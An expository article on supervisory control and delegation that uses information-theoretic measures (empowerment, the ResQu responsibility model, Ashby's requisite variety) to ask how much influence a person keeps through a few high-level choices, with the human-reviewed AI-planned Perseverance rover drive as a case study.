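# Supervisory control and delegation: how to measure human influence exercised through a few high-level choices

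## What is supervisory control, and how does a person steer a system without operating it?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person gives goals, plans or corrections from time to time and an automated system acts in between. A pilot who sets an autopilot works this way, and so do the operators of power stations, chemical plants and planetary rovers. This is a form of delegation, in which a delegator hands a task to a delegate, human or machine, that decides the details itself. Engineers have studied supervisory control since the 1960s, mainly to make machines safer and easier to run. It is hard to measure how much influence a person keeps over an outcome after making a few large choices and leaving all the small ones to a machine.

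### Steering across a delay

The idea of supervisory control came from work on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person moves from a distance. Early ones in the 1940s let an operator outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it, and the arm followed the operator's hand immediately. An arm on the Moon or Mars can't follow an operator on Earth this way, because a radio signal takes more than two seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and minutes to reach Mars. An operator who steers continuously with such a delay is correcting a position the arm has already left, and the corrections also arrive late.

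In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between the operator's controls and the arm. Most people spontaneously began to move a little, stop, wait to see the result and move again. This "move-and-wait" strategy works, but each pause lasts at least as long as the signal's round trip. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed that a computer at the remote site make limited decisions of its own while a person at home base supervised it.

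An early test came from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had people use knobs and switches to move a pair of fingers on a screen, pick up a block and set it in a narrow hole. Three subjects, including McCandlish, worked with delays of up to 12.8 seconds. Their average times rose from between 72 and 91 seconds with no delay to between 230 and 287 seconds with the longest. McCandlish then gave two of the subjects three automatic routines, which grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. The most interesting result is the drop in commands. At the longest delay, the average number fell by about a third, from about 30 to 20.5 for one subject and from about 24 to 16 for the other. One subject took as long as before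 and the other took longer, and with no delay the routines slowed both of them by about half. Still, both found the delayed task much easier with the routines. The experiment can't settle much about speed, because it tested the routines with only two people on one simple task.

Supervisory control can be useful even without a delay. Sheridan pointed out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that a local computer also helps when the arm must react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. The delegate does not have to be remote either.

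### What the supervisor does

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back with summaries instead of raw data. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, replace the staff with a computer. In their strict definition, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer "closes a control loop" through sensors and motors. Closing a loop means measuring a result, comparing it with a target, correcting the error and measuring again. Their looser definition also covers a computer that expands a short command into detailed actions without checking the results, or that condenses data for display. The supervisor may be unable to tell which of these the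 computer is doing, because everything the supervisor sees or does passes through it.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed what is left for the person to do. Five roles have become standard:

- planning, which means deciding what to have the computer do, including any subgoals
- teaching, which means putting the plan into a form the computer can execute
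- monitoring the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its target values
- intervening to stop a task, start another or take over by hand
- learning from experience what the next plan needs

These happen at different intervals. The person makes small adjustments while monitoring, at short intervals. After a longer interval, the person intervenes and returns to teaching, and only over the long run uses lessons to make new plans. The division of labour also varies from plant to plant. In a nuclear power station of the 1980s, according to Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop, electronics triggered the emergency systems in an extreme fault, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely themselves.

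For example, a supervisor who wants an undersea arm to take a nut off a bolt might press a button that stands for that job. A computer near the supervisor, which Sheridan called the human-interactive computer, translates the command and sends it over a link that may be slow or limited in bandwidth. A second computer, the task-interactive one, sits with the arm. It closes the fingers on the nut, turns them half a revolution and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats the cycle. This fast loop may run a dozen times without input from the supervisor. The slow loop runs through the supervisor, who learns that the nut is off, or notices that the arm has been turning for too long, and then sends the next command, stops the arm or changes the force setting.

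One supervisor can run many task computers at once, because the slow loop needs attention only now and then. But supervisors are further from the work and can lose track of what the system is doing. Sheridan and Hennessy give the simple example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". The door closes by itself unless the operator overrides it, and one push of a button reverses it.

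### How much to hand over, and which choices to keep

*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes direct control and supervisory control as two ends of a range. Sheridan and William Verplank divided that range into ten levels of automation in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything without help. At level 5 the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 the computer carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. If the supervisor does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

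The scale is based on who selects an action and who carries it out. It does not measure how much the decision affects, so "approve this" is at level 5 whether it concerns a valve or a whole factory. To assess influence, it is more useful to sort choices by what they determine.

Choosing which system to deploy determines what kind of delegate will do the work, and therefore many later actions that nobody will specify individually. Setting an objective defines success but leaves the method open. Approving a plan comes later, when the person can compare a specific proposal with what they wanted. Intervening happens during the work, so the person has to decide when to act as well as what to do. The five roles cover these choices unevenly. Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle begins with a system in place and a task goal given, and the supervisor adds the subgoals. By then, the same person or someone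 else has already chosen the system and the objective, which may be the two largest choices.

### Who drove the rover?

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, a car-sized rover that has explored Mars since 2021. Signals take about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody can drive it by joystick. For 28 years, over several missions, human planners studied the terrain, laid out waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent them to the rover. In December 2025, JPL delegated the choice of waypoints to a generative AI model for two drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these drives, which covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

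The model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers decided to have Claude set the waypoints and gave it data and experience from years of driving. Claude examined orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, reviewed the route and changed it slightly. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the human drivers divided the route there more finely before sending the plan to the rover. On Mars, the rover's own navigation system did the steering, according to ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human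 Control For Two Days*.

JPL's announcement opened by crediting the AI with a safe route made "without the input of human route planners". That description fits the first draft better than the route the rover received, which the drivers had edited. The phrase "without human control" in ScienceAlert's headline is a greater overstatement, because people chose the system, checked the plan and released it, all for a mission that NASA had defined years before. The team delegated drafting the route, and had delegated steering between waypoints long before that. Planning sat near level 5 of the scale and steering well above it, since no one approved each turn of the wheels. The operators had little chance to intervene during the two drives because they see the results only afterwards, so most of their control had to come before the commands left Earth.

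### Counting influence in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides one way to measure how much influence the engineers exercised when they approved a route.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails on a fair coin. Four equally likely options take two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. In general, n equally likely options take log₂ n bits.

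Entropy extends this to options that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty of a variable in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Sheridan used the same quantity to measure what an operator knows about a machine. If the machine could be in any of sixteen states and the operator has no idea which, the uncertainty is 4 bits. If the operator gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each, the uncertainty falls to 1.5 bits, so the operator's knowledge amounts to 2.5 bits.

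Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells you about another on average. Suppose a faulty switch leaves a lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, and someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. You have 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before you look at the switch and still have 0.47 bits afterward because of the fault, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is 0.53 bits. This figure depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If the person chooses "on" nine times in ten, it drops to 0.21 bits, and if they never touch the switch, it is zero.

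Channel capacity removes that dependence on habit by measuring the most information, in bits, that an input can carry to an output under any pattern of use. For the faulty switch, the best pattern is half on and half off, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, however people actually use it. A switch that fails half the time has zero capacity, because its position gives no information about whether the lamp is on. A switch that fails every time has a capacity of one full bit, because "on" reliably produces darkness and a user could learn to press the opposite. Capacity therefore measures how well an input can select among distinguishable results. Empowerment, a measure of influence from research on artificial agents, is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to later states of the world.

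None of these quantities depends on what the results are worth. Sheridan remarked that the information measure is unrelated to what the alternatives mean. Moray (1980) similarly noted in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that two events can carry equal statistical information but differ greatly in importance to an operator.

The Mars drives show how much less information a supervisor's approval can carry than a driver's steering. A driver with no signal delay who chose left, right or straight ahead once per metre over the 456 metres could send up to about 720 bits. Approving or rejecting two finished routes carries at most two bits. The engineers also sent information through the data they gave the model and the stretch of route they redrew, but their decision to release each drive was a yes or a no. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got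 out. Approving a bad route could have stranded Perseverance too, but the approval would still count as at most one bit, because a count of bits doesn't measure how much depends on a decision.

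## Why do measures that count bits rate a deployment decision as almost nothing?

A single choice from a short menu carries very few bits, whether it is approving the rover's route or choosing the AI system that will make an organisation's decisions for years. Two measures of influence based on information theory rate such a choice at or near zero, for different reasons. Empowerment counts the results a person could select, and the ResQu model estimates how much of a joint decision comes from the human rather than the machine.

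### Empowerment and its ceiling

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, were looking for a rule of behaviour that would suit any animal or robot, even one with no particular task. They noticed that social status, money and mobility in board games all give their holder more options. They proposed that an agent should seek situations from which it could bring about many different results. To measure this, they took the channel capacity from the agent's actions to what it senses afterwards:

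empowerment = max I(X; S)

Here X is the sequence of actions over some number of steps, S is the state after the last step, and I(X; S) is the mutual information between them. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent never has to follow the distribution that achieves this maximum.

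Mutual information alone would not be enough, because it has no direction. A barometer and the weather carry information about each other, but moving the needle does not bring rain. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, explains that capacity avoids this problem by assuming that the agent sets the input freely. Any information about the input in the result must then have come from the action.

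When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. One of Klyubin and colleagues' examples is an agent on an endless grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells (2.32 bits), and after five steps in any of 61 (5.93 bits). If the agent can push a nearby box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also choose where the box ends up. If it can't sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

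The number of available actions limits the score, no matter how complex the world is. The proof uses |A| for the number of options at each step and T for the number of steps.

1. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains after someone sees the result: I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S).
2. The remaining uncertainty, H(X | S), can't be negative, so I(X; S) is at most H(X).
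3. Entropy is highest when all sequences are equally likely. There are |A| multiplied by itself T times possible sequences, so H(X) is at most T·log₂|A|.

Empowerment is therefore at most T·log₂|A| bits. The agent on the grid has five options at each of five steps, so its maximum is 11.6 bits. Its actual empowerment is only about half of that, because many of its 3,125 possible sequences end in the same cell.

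This proof holds whatever machinery lies between the action and the result. The machinery affects only H(X | S), by making the results of different actions easier or harder to tell apart. Good machinery can bring the score up to the ceiling but not above it. A single yes-or-no choice therefore scores at most one bit, whether it rings a bell or starts a power station.

Watching the results along the way doesn't raise the limit either. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the same limit for a person who sees each new state before choosing the next action. Feedback helps the person choose well, but each step still allows only one choice from the same set of actions.

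### The director and the caseworker

For example, a benefits agency might decide 1,000,000 applications a year, each with a yes or a no. A caseworker decides 5,000 of them by hand, and an automated system decides the rest. The agency's director chooses between two systems, A and B, which would decide 200,000 applications differently. To compare the director's influence with the caseworker's, we treat the year's applications as given and define the later state as the agency's full record of decisions at the end of the year.

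The director makes one choice between two options, so their influence is at most 1 bit. It reaches that maximum because system A and system B produce different records. The caseworker makes 5,000 choices between two options, so their influence can reach 5,000 bits if they are free to decide every case either way. Measured in bits, the caseworker then has 5,000 times as much influence as the director. But the director's choice changes 200,000 outcomes, while the caseworker can change at most 5,000, so the director has 40 times as much influence when measured by outcomes changed.

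The number of disputed applications has almost no effect on the director's score. The choice would count as 1 bit whether the two systems disagreed on one application or on all 995,000. Having more options or choosing more often would raise the score only slightly. A director with 1,000 systems to choose from would have about 10 bits, and one who chose between A and B every month would have at most 12 bits a year. To match the caseworker in a single choice, the director would need 2 to the power of 5,000 systems, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

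The director's choice changes 200,000 outcomes but counts as only one bit because those outcomes all depend on the same choice. Suppose you know what each system would decide but think the director is equally likely to choose either. You then have 1 bit of uncertainty about each disputed application, and learning the director's choice removes all of it. Adding these up would give 200,000 bits, but that would count the same bit 200,000 times. Once you see the result of one disputed application, you know which system is running and can work out the other 199,999, so they add no new information. The caseworker's decisions don't predict one another in this way, so each can add a full bit.

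This makes sense for a theory of communication. The caseworker could spell out a message of about 600 characters in the agency's records by choosing which applications to approve, while the director could send only a yes or a no. Bits correctly measure the length of these messages, but they don't measure the effect on who gets the money, which is what an applicant cares about.

The 5,000-to-1 ratio also depends on treating every decision as a separate result that somebody records. If only the total number of approvals matters, the caseworker can produce 5,001 different totals, or 12.3 bits instead of 5,000, while the director still has 1 bit as long as the two systems approve different numbers. Salge and colleagues note that researchers can deliberately focus empowerment on one aspect of the world by limiting which results they count. The original definition counts only what the agent senses,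 so a director who never saw any of the decisions would score zero.

### ResQu and the human share of a decision

Empowerment treats the machine as part of the world that a person acts on. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead treat the human and the machine as partners and ask how much the human adds. Their measure is a ratio of two entropies:

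Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action that finally happens. The automation variables are what the machine measured, how it analysed the measurements and which action it selected. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once you know the automation variables. Douer and Meyer attribute all of that remainder to the human. The share is 0 if the automation variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

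For example, suppose a system recommends approving half of all applications and a caseworker departs from its recommendation one time in ten, equally often in both directions. The uncertainty about each decision is 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain after you see the recommendation. The caseworker's share is therefore 47 percent, which is large for someone who agrees with the system nine times in ten. The share would be the same if the caseworker rolled a ten-sided die to decide when to disagree, because the ratio measures how independent the decisions are of the recommendations, not whether the caseworker's judgement is good.

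Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, after which a human decides whether to engage. Human and machine each have a detection sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from other objects, measured as the distance between the average readings for the two groups in standard deviations. Each also has a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they call something a target. The calculation assumes an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and optimally combines its classification with their own observation.

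When the human and the machine have the same threshold, the human share depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's. The share is below 20 percent when this ratio is above two, and very close to zero when it is above three. When the ratio is below one third, the human has almost the whole share. When the two are equally sensitive, the human share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are good and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to follow it.

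The human has the last word in every one of these cases. The share is also the same whether the weapon waits for the human's approval or fires unless the human stops it. These two arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation. They get the same share because the calculation ignores time pressure, and without time pressure the operator has the same information and makes the same decision in both.

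The human's share can be larger when the operator and the machine have different thresholds. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human's share is under 10 percent when their thresholds are similar, but 40 to 50 percent when one threshold is more than ten times the other. The thresholds differ because the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes differently. If the designers mainly wanted to avoid missing targets, an operator who worries about hitting civilians has good reason to discount the machine's alarms, no matter how sensitive the machine is.

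Real operators are not ideal, so in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested their model on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played a factory inspector who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a classification system's output. Each participant did 100 trials with each of two systems, the first 50 of them for practice. Sixty students took part in the first experiment, and another 30, all with low sensitivity, took part in the second.

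| Experiment | Participant's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Thresholds | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | Same | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1.0 | 2.3 | Same | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1.0 | Same | 87% | 85% |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | Same | 47% | 60% |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.3 | Same | 12% | 43% |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.3 | Very different | 73% | 85% |

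The correlation between the predicted and measured averages is 0.98, but it comes from only six pairs of numbers, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. The model ranks the conditions well, but in both experiments, weak participants working with a strong system kept more than three times the share it predicted. This is the most relevant case for supervising advanced AI.

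Douer and Meyer found that participants kept their share of the influence because they overrated their own ability and gave the light too little weight. In the first experiment, participants working with the system reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to copy the light every time. A larger human share is therefore not always good.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found the opposite extreme in a calculation for an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors there report when a milk container is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. Even so, 99.975 percent of alerts are correct, while operators estimate that their own judgment of whether a container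 is empty is right only 90 percent of the time.

Even when the operator suspects that an alert is false, the container is 99.8 percent likely to be empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels and a needless check costs 750, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. Under that policy the sensor determines the action, and the operator's share is zero.

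Douer and colleagues also asked five people at the factory how responsible an operator would be for ruining about 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. The control-room operator assigned little responsibility. The shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and the finance and quality managers gave scores similar to the supervisor's. Five people are too few to show how common this reaction is. Still, the calculation has no quantity for the person who bought the sensors or decided that one reading was enough to start a flush.

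### Why the person who chose the system drops out of ResQu

Douer and Meyer assume that the human and machine together form a stationary system, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time. They need this assumption because entropy depends on probabilities, and estimating those requires many observations under the same conditions. They also assume that the system is ergodic, so that a long enough series of observations shows what the probabilities are. These assumptions suit an operator who handles thousands of alerts, but not a director who chooses a system once, before the observations begin.

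At the benefits agency, the observations might cover a year of decisions by system A. The director's choice is the same for every application that year, so its entropy is zero. The machine's variables determine each of the 995,000 automated decisions, so the human share of them is 0. The share would also have been 0 if the director had chosen system B, even though 200,000 people would have received a different decision.

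Even if the system changed halfway through the year, the measure would still miss the director's influence. When a system changes, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times until it settles down. That would give a human share of 0 both before and after the switch, and neither calculation would include the switch itself.

A deeper reason would apply even if the director chose a new system for every application. The top of the fraction counts only the uncertainty left after you know the machine's variables. A director acts entirely through the machine, so once you know what the machine selected, knowing the director's choice removes no further uncertainty. ResQu therefore attributes to the machine everything that passes through it, including the effects of a human decision to use it.

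Douer and Meyer's model also gives no share to whoever sets the machine's threshold. They recognise that a threshold can reflect the values of the organisation that deploys the system, but their model treats it as a fixed number that someone has already programmed. If a manager changed the threshold by a factor of more than ten, the operator's share could rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but the manager would still have no share, despite changing how the whole system behaves.

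This limits what ResQu can answer. Its developers had the narrower aim of helping engineers and regulators compare designs by predicting how much the eventual user would contribute. They set aside pivotality, which is whether one agent's action made the difference in a particular case, because someone designing a system needs an average over future cases. A director could use ResQu to choose between two systems, but the score would measure the contribution of the caseworkers who have to work with them, not the director's.

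*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later confirmed that a single past event is not enough to calculate Resp(Z), because one observation of each variable doesn't reveal its probabilities. The paper proposed two substitutes. The first compares what the person believed when they acted with what they would have believed from the system's information alone and from their own information alone. The closer their belief is to the one based on the system's information, the smaller their share of responsibility. The second compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best action available, given what they knew.

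These substitutes could in principle apply to the director, for instance by treating a supplier's test report as the system's information. They would show whether the director relied on the report and whether the choice was reasonable. The 200,000 disputed applications would matter only as part of what the director expected to gain or lose. Neither substitute measures how much changed as a result of the decision.

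### What counting bits is good for

Bit measures have the advantage of not requiring anyone to know what a person wants. Klyubin and colleagues presented this as the main benefit of using information theory, since the alternative is to design a new measure of success for every agent and task. Giving the director credit for 200,000 outcomes requires assuming that those outcomes matter, and perhaps that some matter more than others. Counting bits requires only a list of actions, a list of results and the probabilities that connect them.

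Increasing a person's empowerment can be useful in practice. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person trapped by four heavy blocks and an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One version of the assistant tried to infer the goal. It succeeded in all 100 trials when it had only two possible goals to consider and one was right, but in only 55 percent when the true goal was missing from its list and 50 percent when it had to consider every cell. It sometimes put a block on the person's goal. Another version increased the person's empowerment instead and succeeded every time, although the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6. Real users also landed a simulated spacecraft successfully more often with an assistant that maximised a rough substitute for empowerment.

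Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant which ignores people's goals can choose to give them a board of irrelevant switches instead of a tool that gets them what they want. Empowerment worked in the simulation because being able to reach more cells also made it easier to reach the right one.

Bit measures are most trustworthy when the result is zero. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result. The agent has no control, so its empowerment is zero. If a program at the benefits agency overwrote the caseworker's decisions every night, the caseworker could work through all 5,000 files and still have a capacity of zero. A rule that only requires a human to make each decision would count this as human involvement. The director's score would also be zero if systems A and B agreed on every application, no matter how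 long the agency had spent choosing between them.

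## How can a choice worth one bit change so much?

A choice worth one bit can have large effects if it puts something in charge that then makes thousands of choices of its own. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early account of how this works in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The book's last chapter, "Amplifying Regulation", is about regulators, which keep something steady, such as the temperature of a room, despite disturbances.

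### Choosing a regulator

Ashby started with a limit on what any regulator can do. The limit can be shown with a table of outcomes that has nine rows and three columns, in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. A disturbance picks the row. The regulator sees the row and picks the column, trying to get the same outcome every time. In the first row, any column will do. In the second row, the regulator has to switch columns, because the first column doesn't contain that outcome again. After three rows it has used every column, so the fourth row must produce a new outcome. Each outcome can cover at most three rows, so nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three different outcomes.

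Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits. In those terms,

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is the law of requisite variety. No invention can overcome it, because it follows from how a table can be arranged, whatever the regulator is made of. The regulator must also receive information about which disturbance has occurred, so it can't remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel.

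One of Ashby's exercises describes a general who lacks the capacity to answer every enemy move personally. The general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each pass on 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's 10 million. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits.

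But a person can also choose or build another regulator. Suppose a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day, and each correction is a choice between warming and cooling. If someone can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of design decisions, it will make 36,500 bits of correct selections in a year, about 36 times as many. The ratio can be much higher for a buyer. Ashby imagines someone whose equipment suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second choosing a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. That choice is worth 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then deals with every fluctuation for years.

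The amount of regulation that follows from the choice grows, but the choice stays the same size, since the buyer still picks one item out of three and can bring about only three results. Ashby compared this with a crane. An engineer who designs cranes knows that the lifting power comes from coal or oil, not the driver's arm, but for someone who has to load a ship, the crane still makes it possible to move a locomotive. The law of requisite variety rules out direct magnification, just as the conservation of energy does for the crane, but it allows what Ashby called supplementation, which means drawing on another source.

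For regulation, the other source is information. Ashby's example is a team of twenty mechanics who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't adjust the controls in every room as the weather changes, but they may be able to keep 2,000 air-conditioners in working order. Part of the extra information comes from the air-conditioners' designers and makers. The rest comes from the rooms, because each machine measures the air around it and the mechanics never have to see the readings.

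In another exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp consists of 15,000 dots that can each have any of ten intensities, but 1.6 bits if the Queen picks it from three finished designs. Both figures are correct because bits measure the selection from a set of possibilities, not the thing selected. By the time the Queen chose, other people had ruled out almost every possible pattern of dots.

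Ashby thought that the same method could amplify intelligence, since solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from many candidates. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news story about Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", quotes the remark that any random sequence will contain all the answers if it is long enough. Producing candidates is therefore easy, and the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. In the cybernetics book, Ashby expected that such a machine would have to veto one state after another until it reached an acceptable one. The person would supply the test for what is acceptable, which may be short, and the machine would search.

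### Passwords and switches

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. Optimization means steering the world into a smaller set of states than it would otherwise reach, so narrowing sixteen equally likely outcomes to four is two bits of optimization. One bit of observation can unlock more than one bit of optimization, as in the case of a password.

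Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Someone who doesn't know the password has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it, so the channel's capacity for them is about a billionth of a bit. Someone who learns the password can send the full million, so each of its 50 bits unlocks 20,000 bits on average. With a one-bit password, a guess would be right half the time, so the capacity would be half a million bits without knowing the password, and learning it would add the other half million. There is no upper limit on how much one bit can unlock, because the channel behind the password can have any capacity.

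In this example, learning the password opens a wide channel, but the person still has to choose the million bits and send them. The director of the benefits agency never gets such a channel. However much the director learns beforehand, their choice between two systems is worth at most one bit.

The director is more like someone operating a switch that opens or closes 1,000 doors at once. The doors can only be all open or all closed, so the operator chooses between two arrangements and supplies one bit of optimization. Settling the position of every door takes 1,000 bits, and whoever wired the doors together supplied the other 999 by ruling out all the other arrangements.

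This reply fits Ashby's account of selection in stages. Selecting one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person narrows the pack by 2 bits and another by 3, the last 0.7 must still come from somewhere, even if only from a coin toss. The same holds for the doors, but adding up the bits doesn't determine how the builders and the person at the button should share the credit.

### The information a delegate has to gather

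Wiring up doors in advance works when the right response is the same every time. A thermostat has to respond differently at different times, so it needs information about what is happening. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much difference that information can make.

They compared two kinds of control. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and chooses its action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that looking can improve on the best open-loop control by at most the amount of information the controller gathers:

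ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the controller's choice of action. I(X; C) is the mutual information between X and C, and it measures how much the controller has found out about X.

Their main example works like a lamp with a single button that switches it between on and off. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and you want it off. If you can't see it, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about its state whether or not you press the button. If you can see it, you press only when it is on, and the uncertainty falls to zero. If you see the wrong state one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so you have removed 0.53 bits, which is exactly the information you gathered by looking.

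The proof takes three steps.

1. After looking, a closed-loop controller is in the position of an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty, on average H(X | C) instead of H(X). Its action can remove at most ΔH_open of this, so at least H(X | C) − ΔH_open is left.
2. That is how uncertain someone would be who knows which action the controller chose. Anyone who doesn't know is at least as uncertain, so the final entropy of the system can't be lower than this.
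3. The total reduction is the starting entropy H(X) minus the final entropy. It is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open, and H(X) − H(X | C) is I(X; C).

Under this result, one bit of information is worth at most one bit of control only where blind action can't reduce entropy from any starting situation, as with the lamp. A later paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes clear that ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that blind action could achieve from any possible starting situation. For the password, one possible situation is that it is certain to be a string of zeros. A blind controller that typed zeros would then get in and could settle a million bits, so ΔH_open is already a million. The password's 50 bits of information raise the limit to a million and fifty, and the person who uses them to settle a million bits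 stays below it.

Many delegated tasks are more like the lamp than the password, because no fixed series of turns gets a rover past rocks that could be anywhere, and no fixed heating schedule suits all weather. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, points out that the theorem can also be used in reverse, so that if a controller reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, it must have information about its surroundings. A delegator who sends one bit and then goes away can't supply most of that information, so it has to come from the delegate's own sensing. Perseverance's navigation system, for instance, had to sense the terrain itself between the waypoints that JPL's engineers approved.

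A controller can gather information without using it well. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that estimates how far a system is from its target and then moves it by that amount. If the errors in the estimate are typically as large as the distance, the estimate contains half a bit of information, but moving the system the full estimated distance removes no uncertainty. Moving it half the estimated distance removes the full half bit. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, but low entropy isn't enough, since a lamp that is stuck on has zero entropy and can't be turned off.

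### How few corrections are enough

A delegator who stays involved can sometimes keep a system stable with very little information. The data-rate theorem, which engineers developed for controllers that receive measurements over a limited communication link, gives the minimum.

The theorem applies to linear systems, in which each error grows or shrinks by a constant factor at every step. A system may have several such errors, called modes, and engineers write the factor for each as λ. If |λ| is less than 1, the error dies out by itself. If it is more than 1, the mode is unstable and the error keeps growing until somebody corrects it. To stabilise the system, the controller must receive information at a rate of more than

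Σ log₂|λ| bits per step

where the sum covers only the unstable modes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, describe this sum as the rate at which the system generates entropy when nobody controls it.

For example, suppose an error grows eightfold every week, so that the threshold is log₂ 8 = 3 bits a week. If you know at the start that the error lies within a certain range, a week later that range is eight times as wide. A message with eight options can specify which eighth of the range contains the error, and you can then correct for it, which brings the range back to its original width. But new disturbances also widen the range a little every week, and eight options are too few to offset that as well, so the range keeps growing.

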